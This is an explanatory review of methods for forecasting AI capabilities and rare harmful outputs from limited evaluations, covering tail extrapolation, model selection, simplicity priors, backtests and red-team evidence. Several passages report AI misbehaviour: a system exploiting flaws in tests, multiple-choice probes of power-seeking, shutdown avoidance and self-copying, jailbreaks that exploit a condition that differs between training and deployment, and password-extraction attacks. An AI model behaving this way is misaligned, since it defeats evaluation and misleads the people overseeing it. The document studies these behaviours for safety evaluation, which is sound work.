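Forecasters can get a single number instead of a range by assuming a shape for the distribution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. Once those parameters are fitted to the data, the assumed shape determines all the higher moments. Singh and Singh fitted this distribution to the counts from 64 attempts per task. For the smaller system on MATH, the fit gave an 8.7% chance of no success in 1,000 attempts,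 compared with 6.6% from the full data. On GSM8K, it gave 0.001% instead of 0.21%, because a smooth curve cannot represent one very hard problem among many easy ones. The beta distribution may still predict well on other tasks.

### A bound for a limited number of tasks

An evaluator with few tasks can still get a valid range for pass@k without assuming any shape, using only the share of tasks with no success. Suppose 200 randomly chosen tasks get 16 attempts each, and 188 of them produce no harmful output. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of such tasks lies between about 0.90 and 0.97 with 95% confidence. Singh and Singh show that if this share lies between a and b after n attempts, the chance of no harmful output in k attempts lies between

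a^(k/n) and b.

The upper limit holds because further attempts can't undo a harmful output. For the lower limit, let x be the probability that a given task produces no harmful output in 16 attempts. Its probability of producing none in 1,000 is x^62.5, since 1,000/16 = 62.5. By Jensen's inequality, for a fixed average of x, the average of x^62.5 is lowest when all tasks have the same x. The lower limit is therefore 0.90^62.5, or about 0.0014.

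The chance that a task produces no harmful output in 1,000 attempts is between 0.0014 and 0.97. The lower end applies if all tasks have the same chance of producing harmful output, in which case nearly all of them eventually do. The upper end applies if 3% of tasks produce it reliably and the others never do. Testing more tasks would barely narrow this range. Even if the evaluator knew that the share of tasks with no harmful output in the observed attempts was exactly 0.94, the range would still run from 0.02 to 0.94. The full counts of harmful outputs per task can narrow it, for example by showing whether tasks with one harmful output tend to have several. Singh and Singh describe how to combine these counts with sampling error but do not carry out the calculation.

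### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Most users send different queries rather than repeating one a thousand times. If the queries are drawn independently from one distribution and each gets one answer, the chance of no harmful output in k queries is (1 − μ)^k, where μ is the average probability of harm. One answer per query is enough to identify μ, so the moment theorem doesn't rule out a forecast here, but the sample may be too small to estimate μ precisely enough. If an evaluator sees no harmful output in 1,000 queries, μ could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The chance of at least one harmful output in 100,000 queries could then be anywhere from zero to almost 100%.

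OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a direct way to estimate such rates, by running a new system in realistic conversations before release. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

A query that gets a safe answer may still have had a small chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating this chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test to forecast the highest among many more queries.

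The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It relies on the assumption that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent has halved from −6 to −3, and the straight line implies that it halves again with each further factor of ten. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−1.5, or 3%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^−0.75, or 18%.

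The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. The tail of one type, the Gumbel distribution, gives this straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with scaling laws and partly because it worked. The theory doesn't guarantee that the elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, or that ten scores from a small test are far enough into the tail for the approximation to hold.

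In the main experiment, researchers had an AI system write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured the probability that four Claude systems would give a particular harmful answer, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while the normal-distribution method was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of the chance that at least one query gets the harmful answer were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

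A system can give the same information in many different words, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues looked for a key term instead of one specific answer. They sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries, and correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases. Sampling this many answers takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes estimating a query's probability of harm with less compute by steering the system towards harmful answers, then correcting mathematically for the steering.

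Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as "health assistant" roles with different personalities, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer needs a forecast.

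These are good results for such a simple method. But the experiments only covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, and the queries always came from the same source as those in the test, whereas real attackers adapt their queries to the system.

### Bias and missing kinds of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies the sources of this method's errors. Some error remains even if the tail is exactly straight, and the standard version of the method tends to forecast too high. It plots the highest of 1,000 scores as if one query in 1,001 exceeded it. On average (in logarithms), that score is about 1.8 times as rare as its plotted position, while the tenth-highest score is only about 5% rarer. The top points are therefore too close together on the rarity axis, and the fitted line rises too fast. When the deployment is 100 times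 the size of the test, the average forecast equals the highest score one would expect from a deployment 4.6 times that size. The paper shows that adjusting the plotted positions can remove this bias exactly, though the random error remains.

If the tail is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that the test misses. Suppose that one query in a hundred million belongs to a kind that easily produces harm. A test of a million queries has a 99% chance of containing none, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a straight line through them can't predict the harm from the rare kind, even if it fits perfectly.

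A large enough test would eventually contain the rare kind, so more data can close this gap, unlike the permanent one in the moment theorem. This gap also becomes permanent if the test comes from a different distribution that excludes the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when the test and deployment distributions are very close by standard measures of distance, their highest scores can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough.

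The tests used real user messages marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven systems, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, forecasts from 44 messages were too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each system's forecasts were worst, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend as systems got larger. In a separate analysis of five other measures, such as the length or toxicity of replies, forecasts from 5,000 messages were too high on average for four. A developer can't count on the method's built-in bias as a safety margin, because other errors may outweigh it.

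Rare-event simulation avoids extrapolation by searching for bad cases while keeping track of how unlikely they are. In the version by Eshra and colleagues, the evaluator first draws prompts from a defined distribution and keeps, say, the most severe tenth. A random search then generates new prompts that are at least as severe, and the evaluator again keeps the top tenth. If three rounds lead to a sample in which 30% of prompts cross the severity limit, the estimated probability of crossing it is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often systems would produce extremely long replies. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another system's vocabulary, so the results can be used to compare systems but not to estimate how often users will encounter the behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe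 failures may be dangerous.

### Training a system to be forecastable

Their own remedy is to change the system so that the forecast works. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test set and compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the other set. The forecastability loss is

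Σ w_j·(forecast_j − actual_j)²,

where actual_j is the j-th highest score in the larger set, forecast_j is the line's prediction for it, and w_j is a weight. The sum covers only scores rarer than any in the test set. Training then adjusts the system's parameters to reduce this loss, much as ordinary training reduces prediction errors.

A system could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any training signal that would raise a task's risk score. Because the tasks share the same parameters, a score could still rise as a side effect, so they also measured the actual risk in every experiment.

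The main experiment used a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were powerful attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to reduce its risk lowered the error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance.

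Results on the toxic messages were more modest. The first attempts improved forecasts, but the systems stopped giving usable replies, and many replies were mostly asterisks. A version that penalises large changes to the risk scores kept replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

This approach makes the straight-line assumption more accurate for the tasks used in training, and in the experiments the improvement carried over to new sets of the same kinds of task. It requires deployment-sized sets of scored tasks during training, so it is most useful to a developer who can meet that requirement once and then needs many forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum have not shown that it works for systems with more than 8 billion parameters or for kinds of attack missing from the training tasks.

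## What can justify restricting the family

A straight line, a bend at x = 3 and a plateau from x = 3 can all fit the record in the running example perfectly. Anyone who forecasts a crossing at x = 5 has therefore excluded some curves for reasons other than fit. A forecaster might argue that the excluded curves are too complicated, that they conflict with what we know about AI development, or that the forecasting method has worked before.

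### Penalties for extra parameters

Statisticians often trade fit against simplicity using the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For each candidate family, the forecaster finds the best-fitting curve and calculates

AIC = −2 ln L + 2d or

BIC = −2 ln L + d ln n,

then picks the family with the lowest value. L is the probability of the record under the best-fitting curve, d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of results. An extra parameter has to raise 2 ln L by more than 2 to be worthwhile under AIC, and by more than ln n under BIC.

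*Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) sets out guarantees for both criteria when the record is large. If some candidate family contains the true rule, the probability that BIC picks the smallest such family approaches 1 as the record grows. If no candidate contains it, AIC's choice eventually predicts about as well as the best candidate. With a small record, a family that contains the true rule may not predict best. In a simulation where the true rule had ten parameters, the ten-parameter model was the best predictor with 2,000 observations but not with 100 or 500.

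The choice of penalty can change a safety forecast. Suppose the gentle curve in the running example is the truth, and each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 1. AIC selects a quadratic over a straight line more often than not once there are about 23 measurements per generation, but BIC does so only from about 62. With 40 measurements per generation, AIC usually selects the quadratic and BIC usually selects the straight line. The straight line forecasts a height of about 14 at x = 6, but the true height is 11.15, on the other side of the threshold.

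Neither AIC nor BIC can detect a bend at x = 3. Straight lines have two parameters, a starting height and a slope, and so do lines that rise until x = 3 and then stay flat. Both families fit the record equally well, so they get the same AIC and BIC scores, but one forecasts 14 and the other 8. Letting the slope change at x = 3 adds a parameter and worsens both scores, whether or not the true curve bends there.

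The guarantees also concern a different kind of prediction, because Ding and colleagues define prediction error on new data from the same distribution as the old. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, note that AIC and its variants are based on estimates of error at the inputs already in the record, which is not the relevant error for extrapolation. They propose other estimators for extrapolation.

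### Priors that favour short descriptions

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a much more general preference for simplicity, which covers every rule a computer could follow. Imagine feeding a computer random coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p that produces x, leaving out programs that only add unnecessary bits to a shorter one. A rule whose program is 10 bits shorter starts with 1,024 times as much probability.

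*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes two guarantees for such priors. The first is that the predictions converge to the true probabilities if the data come from any probability distribution that a computer could calculate. The second holds wherever the data come from. The prior is a weighted mixture that includes every computable predictor, so if a predictor has weight w, the mixture gives each sequence at least w times the probability that the predictor gives it. A forecaster's log loss is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each outcome that occurred. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence.

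A bound on total loss does little to prevent a large error on a single important forecast. Suppose the mixture's total loss can exceed a rival's by at most 10 bits. If the rival assigns probability 1 to the next system crossing the threshold, the mixture assigns 1/1,024, and the system crosses it, then the mixture's loss on that forecast is exactly 10 bits higher than the rival's. The mixture still satisfies the bound if its total loss on all other forecasts is no higher than the rival's.

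The guarantee also depends on log loss, which allows a forecaster to hedge. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that for yes-or-no predictions, some sequence makes every prediction wrong. A developer deciding whether to start a training run has to make a yes-or-no choice.

Nobody can run a universal predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the computer calculates the predictor's prediction for the next symbol and writes down a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be incomputable.

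The length of a description also depends on the language, which is the other main difficulty. A translator program can convert descriptions from one universal language to another, so lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant. A long enough record can outweigh this constant, but a record of four results may not. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) proves that the choice of language can overwhelm any finite amount of data. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives the example of Goodman's riddle, in which the odd hypothesis becomes the simpler one if "grue" is a basic word. In the running example, the curve that reaches 20 is as short to describe in a language with z as its basic input as the straight line is in ours.

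Defenders can reply that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, and that computers can approximate the ideal predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders can't use both replies, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour. Sterkenburg adds that any working prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of language, so the advice to approximate the ideal gives very little guidance on which method to use.

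### "Saferous" systems

Ebtekar and colleagues give a safety version of Goodman's riddle. Let E be a condition that holds throughout training but stops holding after release. A response is "saferous" if E holds and the response is safe, or if E does not hold and the response is dangerous. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so we could equally well describe the developer as training the system to be saferous. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get around a system's safety training, introduce a condition of this kind.

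As with "grue", the odd word needs the longer definition only in a language where the ordinary word is basic. We therefore can't determine which of the two words a system has learned by counting symbols, unless we have a reason to count in a particular language.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by replacing absolute simplicity with a measure of how long a description must be for someone who already has certain information, such as existing software, data and languages. They call the information a person already has that person's information vantage point. No short program can create information about the outcomes that is missing from the vantage point. They prove that, apart from a small constant, a rival can beat the universal predictor only to the extent that the rival's program contains such information.

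This answer makes the choice of language less arbitrary, because it depends on what the forecaster has. But the theorem still gives only a relative guarantee, that no realistic alternative would have done much better than the predictor. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, the predictor may be wrong.

They leave a rigorous treatment of safety to future work, but their framework suggests that the length of E's description matters. If describing E takes 20 extra bits, a learner with this kind of prior favours "safe" over "saferous" by about a million to one. If the learner already has a short way to represent "this is a test", describing E might take only 3 extra bits, and the odds would be only 8 to 1.

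Even with the language fixed, a forecaster can use a record in two ways. Suppose a long series of tests has found no dangerous capability. If the universal predictor treats past and future as one sequence, the probability it gives to a change at the next step falls towards zero as the record grows. If it instead treats the record as background information for a new sequence, that probability never falls below a fixed minimum. Ebtekar and colleagues show that their theorem applies in both cases, but the first approach minimises loss over the whole history, while the second limits loss on the new part.

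### Priors learned from artificial curves

A forecaster can also build a prior by generating artificial curves and training a network on them. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for scaling curves. A program draws a random curve, adds noise and cuts the curve at some point. The network receives the results before the cut and learns to give a probability distribution for those after it. When the trained network receives a real record, its output approximates the Bayesian forecast under the prior defined by the curve generator.

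The curves show error, so a falling curve means improvement. Some fall without a break, some with one to three breaks, and others fall, rise and fall again. On real scaling curves, the method did better than earlier methods, particularly when there were few results.

Where Lee and colleagues cut the training curves matters for safety forecasts. When a curve falls throughout but has breaks, they always cut it after the last break. No falling curve changes course after the cut, so the network learns to predict that the current pattern will continue. When they cut a curve while it is rising, it always turns down later. They chose these cuts because almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, and allowing for it would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful.

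This is a sensible choice for estimating the benefit of a somewhat larger training run. But the network's error bands then leave out a change of slope just after the last result, which is the possibility that matters most in the running example.

### Reasoning from mechanisms

Knowing what drives progress gives a more direct reason to exclude curves. In the Epoch AI article *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI systems can already do at some minimal level. For tasks they can't do at all, Erdil recommends reasoning from the resources those tasks require.

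Erdil gives several examples of people relying too much on the capabilities of their time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks for which a programmer could specify the rules, but deep learning proved them wrong. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't include programming, mathematics or image generation. On such tasks, near-zero scores give no useful trend to extrapolate.

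Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation and data is enough for human-level performance. A brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30. Developers already use more than that to train a system, but they still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using much less than 10^45 operations, so Erdil takes that as the upper limit for the search. At the high end of Erdil's estimate, developers have used perhaps 10^30 operations in total so far, and that total might grow a thousandfold by 2030. If every power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45 is equally likely to be enough, the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, but considers 10% too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

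This estimate is weak because nobody knows how much computation the search requires. If the upper limit were 10^36, the same calculation would give 50%. If every number of operations were equally likely, instead of every power of ten, it would give about one in a trillion. Treating powers of ten as equally likely is more reasonable here, but the calculation doesn't justify doing so, just as a preference for short descriptions doesn't justify the choice of the language they are written in.

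Cotra suggests a way that time horizons could grow faster. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller parts. AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size, with some systems managing the work of others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The forecast then depends on how much of the work AI systems can divide, which existing results on shorter tasks don't show.

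Physical limits, such as finite energy and manufacturing capacity, are a reason to expect growth to stop eventually. But it could stop before or after crossing the threshold. In the running example, a ceiling rules out a crossing by x = 6 only if the forecaster can show that the ceiling is below 12, or that growth will slow enough before x = 6 to prevent it.

Chip supply and AI-run research affect the slope. As we saw earlier, the record can't show how much of the growth of 2 per generation comes from computation (b) and how much from methods (c). Suppose the forecaster learns that computation will grow half as fast after x = 3. AI-run research might leave progress in methods unchanged or double it. The forecast is then 8 + 3(b/2 + mc), where m is 1 or 2:

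| Sources of past growth | Methods improve as before | Methods improve twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly computation (b = 1.5, c = 0.5) | 11.75 | 13.25 |
| Mostly methods (b = 0.5, c = 1.5) | 13.25 | 17.75 |

The slowdown in chip supply prevents a crossing in only one of these cases. If growth came mostly from methods, and AI-run research doubles the rate at which methods improve, progress speeds up despite the slowdown. If computation and methods both keep improving as before, the steady trend continues.

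So a mechanism replaces an unknown slope with other unknown numbers. This can still be a large improvement, because a forecaster can measure some of those numbers separately. Controlled small-scale experiments help estimate b, and chip orders and data-centre construction give evidence about supply. The effect of AI-run research is harder to estimate, and so is the AI Futures Project's parameter for the difficulty of each doubling of the time horizon.

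### Backtests and graded forecasts

A forecaster who can't measure a mechanism can at least check whether a method would have worked in the past. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using 38 AI systems and six benchmarks, mainly of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

Each method started from either training computation or release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly from that input with an S-shaped curve. Others first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The general measure was either an Elo rating, based on people's choices between pairs of answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarised performance across benchmarks.

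Pimpale and colleagues divided the systems into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best systems, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
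| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 did best, but the forecasts used release date with Elo because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading systems. For January 2026, the forecast score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 87% with the best supporting software and 54% with simple software. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were 66% and 55%. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering where 1 is the standard set by human experts, the forecast was 0.73.

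The backtest gives only indirect support for these forecasts. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, but the forecasts reached about ten months ahead. It also used mostly questions and short instructions, not the long series of actions that agents perform. Most of the data came from before reasoning systems became common, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that the new kind of training used for these systems could speed up progress beyond their forecasts.

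A well-established trend can quickly mislead forecasters. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 through 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecast far too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

Cotra made that judgement ten months before the forecast was due, using a very uncertain measurement. But the new system had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra called the article *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, so this was not the first forecast to be too low. Correcting for a known bias is reasonable, but it requires guessing how large the bias will be next time.

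### A test with changed training conditions

Researchers can repeat the training of small networks under different conditions, which forecasters can rarely do with real events. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested warning signals on 466 training runs that showed "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns a rule that works on new ones. Some networks did arithmetic and others recognised handwritten digits. Howe registered the predictions, and the conditions under which they would fail, before scoring the results.

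A forecaster that combined several signals worked well under unchanged conditions. On digit runs it hadn't seen, its median warning was 10,400 training steps, or 60% of the delay before the network learned the general rule. Howe then tested forecasters on runs where interventions had changed the timing, in some cases by a factor of about 100.

The overall size of the network's weights had been a good guide to timing in ordinary runs, but under the interventions its median warning time fell to zero. The combined forecaster also failed, because the interventions disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms. A forecaster based on known mechanisms still gave 12,400 steps of warning. It combined a measure of what the network had learned with a range of weight sizes that earlier research had linked to generalisation. Alarm thresholds did not transfer between the arithmetic and digit runs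 in either direction.

Howe then studied small language networks as they learned to continue a repeated passage by copying its earlier occurrence. Before they can do this, they develop a simpler circuit that attends to the previous token. In 30 networks that differed only in their random starting point, the copying ability usually appeared about 975 training steps after the circuit. Howe fixed a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the circuit, then tested it under new conditions. The rule was right for all 10 wider networks trained on less repetitive text, and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a different artificial language.

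The gap depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Halving the rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, or about 2,200 steps. Howe found that the ratio between the two times was more stable. In 80 runs, the circuit typically appeared 84% of the way through the training that preceded the ability. A new rule based on this ratio was right for all 5 networks trained at a learning rate Howe hadn't used before.

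Another experiment showed that the circuit isn't always a warning sign. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, then trained 10 networks that could not learn to copy. The circuit raised a false alarm in all 10. The false alarms disappeared when the warning also required early signs of copying behaviour.

Howe studied a single ability with a known precursor, in networks far smaller than commercial systems. Companies usually train their largest system only once, with no comparison runs in which they prevent a capability from developing. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows which circuit to look for.

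### Which changes a backtest covers

The fixed-gap rule passed two blind tests because neither test much changed how long the ability took to develop. A rule based on the ratio would have given similar forecasts in those tests, so passing them was little evidence of which rule was right. The results could distinguish the rules only after a change in the learning rate made their forecasts differ.

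The same applies to capability trends. One hypothesis is that time horizons will keep doubling at the current rate, and another is that they will do so only until chip supply slows. Both predict the same results for any period in which chip supply grew steadily, so fifty successful backtests from such a period would not change the odds between them. A single backtest that included a slowdown could change those odds considerably.

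Ebtekar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose someone has solved any number of prediction problems and learned the complete answer to each. Every possible answer to the next problem is still compatible with that history, and the same number of possible continuations leads to each one. Past success is therefore evidence only if we also assume something about how the next problem resembles the earlier ones, so a track record can't be the original justification for restricting the family.

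For the developer in the running example, simplicity is a reason to start with the straight line, provided that generation number is the right input. Evidence about chips and research methods could narrow the range of slopes after x = 3, perhaps enough to put every remaining forecast on one side of the threshold. If the line had held through several earlier changes in training methods, the developer would have a reason to trust it through another such change, but not through the first slowdown in chip supply.

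## Which safety claims finite evaluations can support

A developer who can't tell whether the system at x = 6 will cross the threshold may still have good evidence about the next generation. How much evidence a safety claim needs depends on what it covers, and developers make at least four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | The system has broken into this test network | One genuine success |
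| Bounded failure rate | The system gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests like these | Enough random cases from the same source, and a reliable way to score them |
| Conditional safety | The next system will stay below the threshold if growth stays within a stated limit | A measurement of the current level with its error, and separate grounds for the limit |
| Permanent safety | No version of the system can ever cross the threshold | A proof that covers every input and every later improvement |

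Showing that an AI system will always be safe would require a proof about how it works, like the proofs engineers use for division circuits. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody understands AI systems well enough to give such a proof.

By contrast, a single genuine success shows that a capability exists, at least in the setting tested. METR (2026) reported in June that its time-horizon measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the system exploited flaws in the tests.

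### The claims ladder

If a developer sees no harmful outputs in an evaluation, the conclusions they can draw depend on how rare the harm would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs.

Kaur compares two hypotheses: that a system gives harmful outputs on a share p of prompts, and that it does so half as often. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

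[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 138, the odds halve. Kaur arranges the claims a clean result can support into a "claims ladder", and the table gives the number of prompts each claim needs.

| Claim after no harmful outputs | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some limit, at 95% confidence | any | any | any | any |
| The odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
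| A system with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Any clean result gives an upper limit on the harm rate, but a shorter test gives a looser limit. The limit is 0.57% after 520 prompts and 0.14% after 2,100, the size of the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed. A clean result on 2,100 prompts supports every claim on the ladder when p is 1%, but only the upper limit when p is 0.01% or less. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, which Kaur considers as a practical maximum, no clean result could halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000.

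Moving up the ladder only means that the evidence favours one harm rate over another. When p is 1%, the lower rate is still one harmful output in 200 prompts, which is far too many if the output would help someone build a weapon. This also explains why, in Kaur's paper, a clean run of 520 prompts can be stronger evidence than a run with a single harmful output. At p = 1%, the expected number of harmful outputs is about five under the higher rate and about three under the lower one. A run with only one therefore also favours the lower rate, but less strongly than a run with none.

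The numbers in the table apply to independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variations of one template. If each template has ten variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, a set of 520 prompts provides about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Evaluators also need to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses, which matters to users because they receive responses, therefore remains unknown.

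The bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Most of those requests came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

### Conditions missing from the tests

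Rare conditions can make a test misleading even when its sample is large. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow but whose customer lives where it snows all the time.

Suppose that one test trip in 10,000 is snowy and the maker runs 1,000 trips. One possible car never fails, while another drives identically on clear roads but fails on 20% of snowy trips. The test has a 90% chance of including no snow, and then the results can't distinguish the two cars. For a customer who drives only in snow, the true failure rate is either 0% or 20%, so any single estimate will be off by at least 10 percentage points for one of the cars.

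Srivastava proves a general version. Let ε be the share of test cases in which the condition occurs, δ its share in actual use, L the difference it makes to the failure rate, and m the number of tests. Then for any method of estimating the failure rate in use, the average error for at least one of the two systems is no less than

(δL/4)·(1 − ε)^m.

For the two cars, this is 4.5 percentage points. The bound shrinks once m is well above 1/ε. In the car example, about 30,000 trips would give a 95% chance of at least one trip in snow. If the condition never occurs in the tests, ε is zero and the bound stays the same no matter how many tests the evaluator runs.

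This is a worst-case result. It assumes that the two systems behave identically whenever the condition is absent, and that the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs and has no cases from actual use. Srivastava says it doesn't imply that typical AI systems behave this way. A car that fails in snow might also drive slightly worse in heavy rain, which would give the tester some warning.

Knowing which condition to test also helps far more than adding cases. The maker would need about 150,000 random trips from the original source to have a 95% chance of seeing the second car fail, but only 14 trips in snow.

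### Upper bounds and probabilistic forecasts

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a system can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out its best performance. For example, better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the memory bugs mentioned earlier from 5% to 100% when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse, because evaluators who are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities could in principle show that attackers won't find one. If someone steals the system, though, attackers can use the same methods as the evaluators.

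Kaur suggests measuring testers' skill by giving them a system known to have the capability. Suppose a team's attack campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold towards "acceptable", and two independent failures shift them 81-fold. If the campaigns succeed against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, one failure shifts the odds only 1.5-fold. Measuring skill this way makes an upper bound more credible, but the evaluator still has to assume that the dangerous capability would be as easy to find in the new system as in the known one.

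Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that existing tests were inadequate but thought more investment could make them adequate. When critics asked whether effective tests were even possible in principle, its head, Marius Hobbhahn, distinguished strict guarantees from probabilistic forecasts. A strict guarantee would rule out a behaviour even under methods of using the system that nobody has invented yet, which Hobbhahn doesn't think is achievable. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of likely capabilities, and the developer treats the system differently if, for example, the 95% upper bound crosses a threshold. Hobbhahn expected researchers to find scaling laws for such forecasts, including laws for how much performance improves as people spend more on eliciting it. They could also learn from errors in past forecasts.

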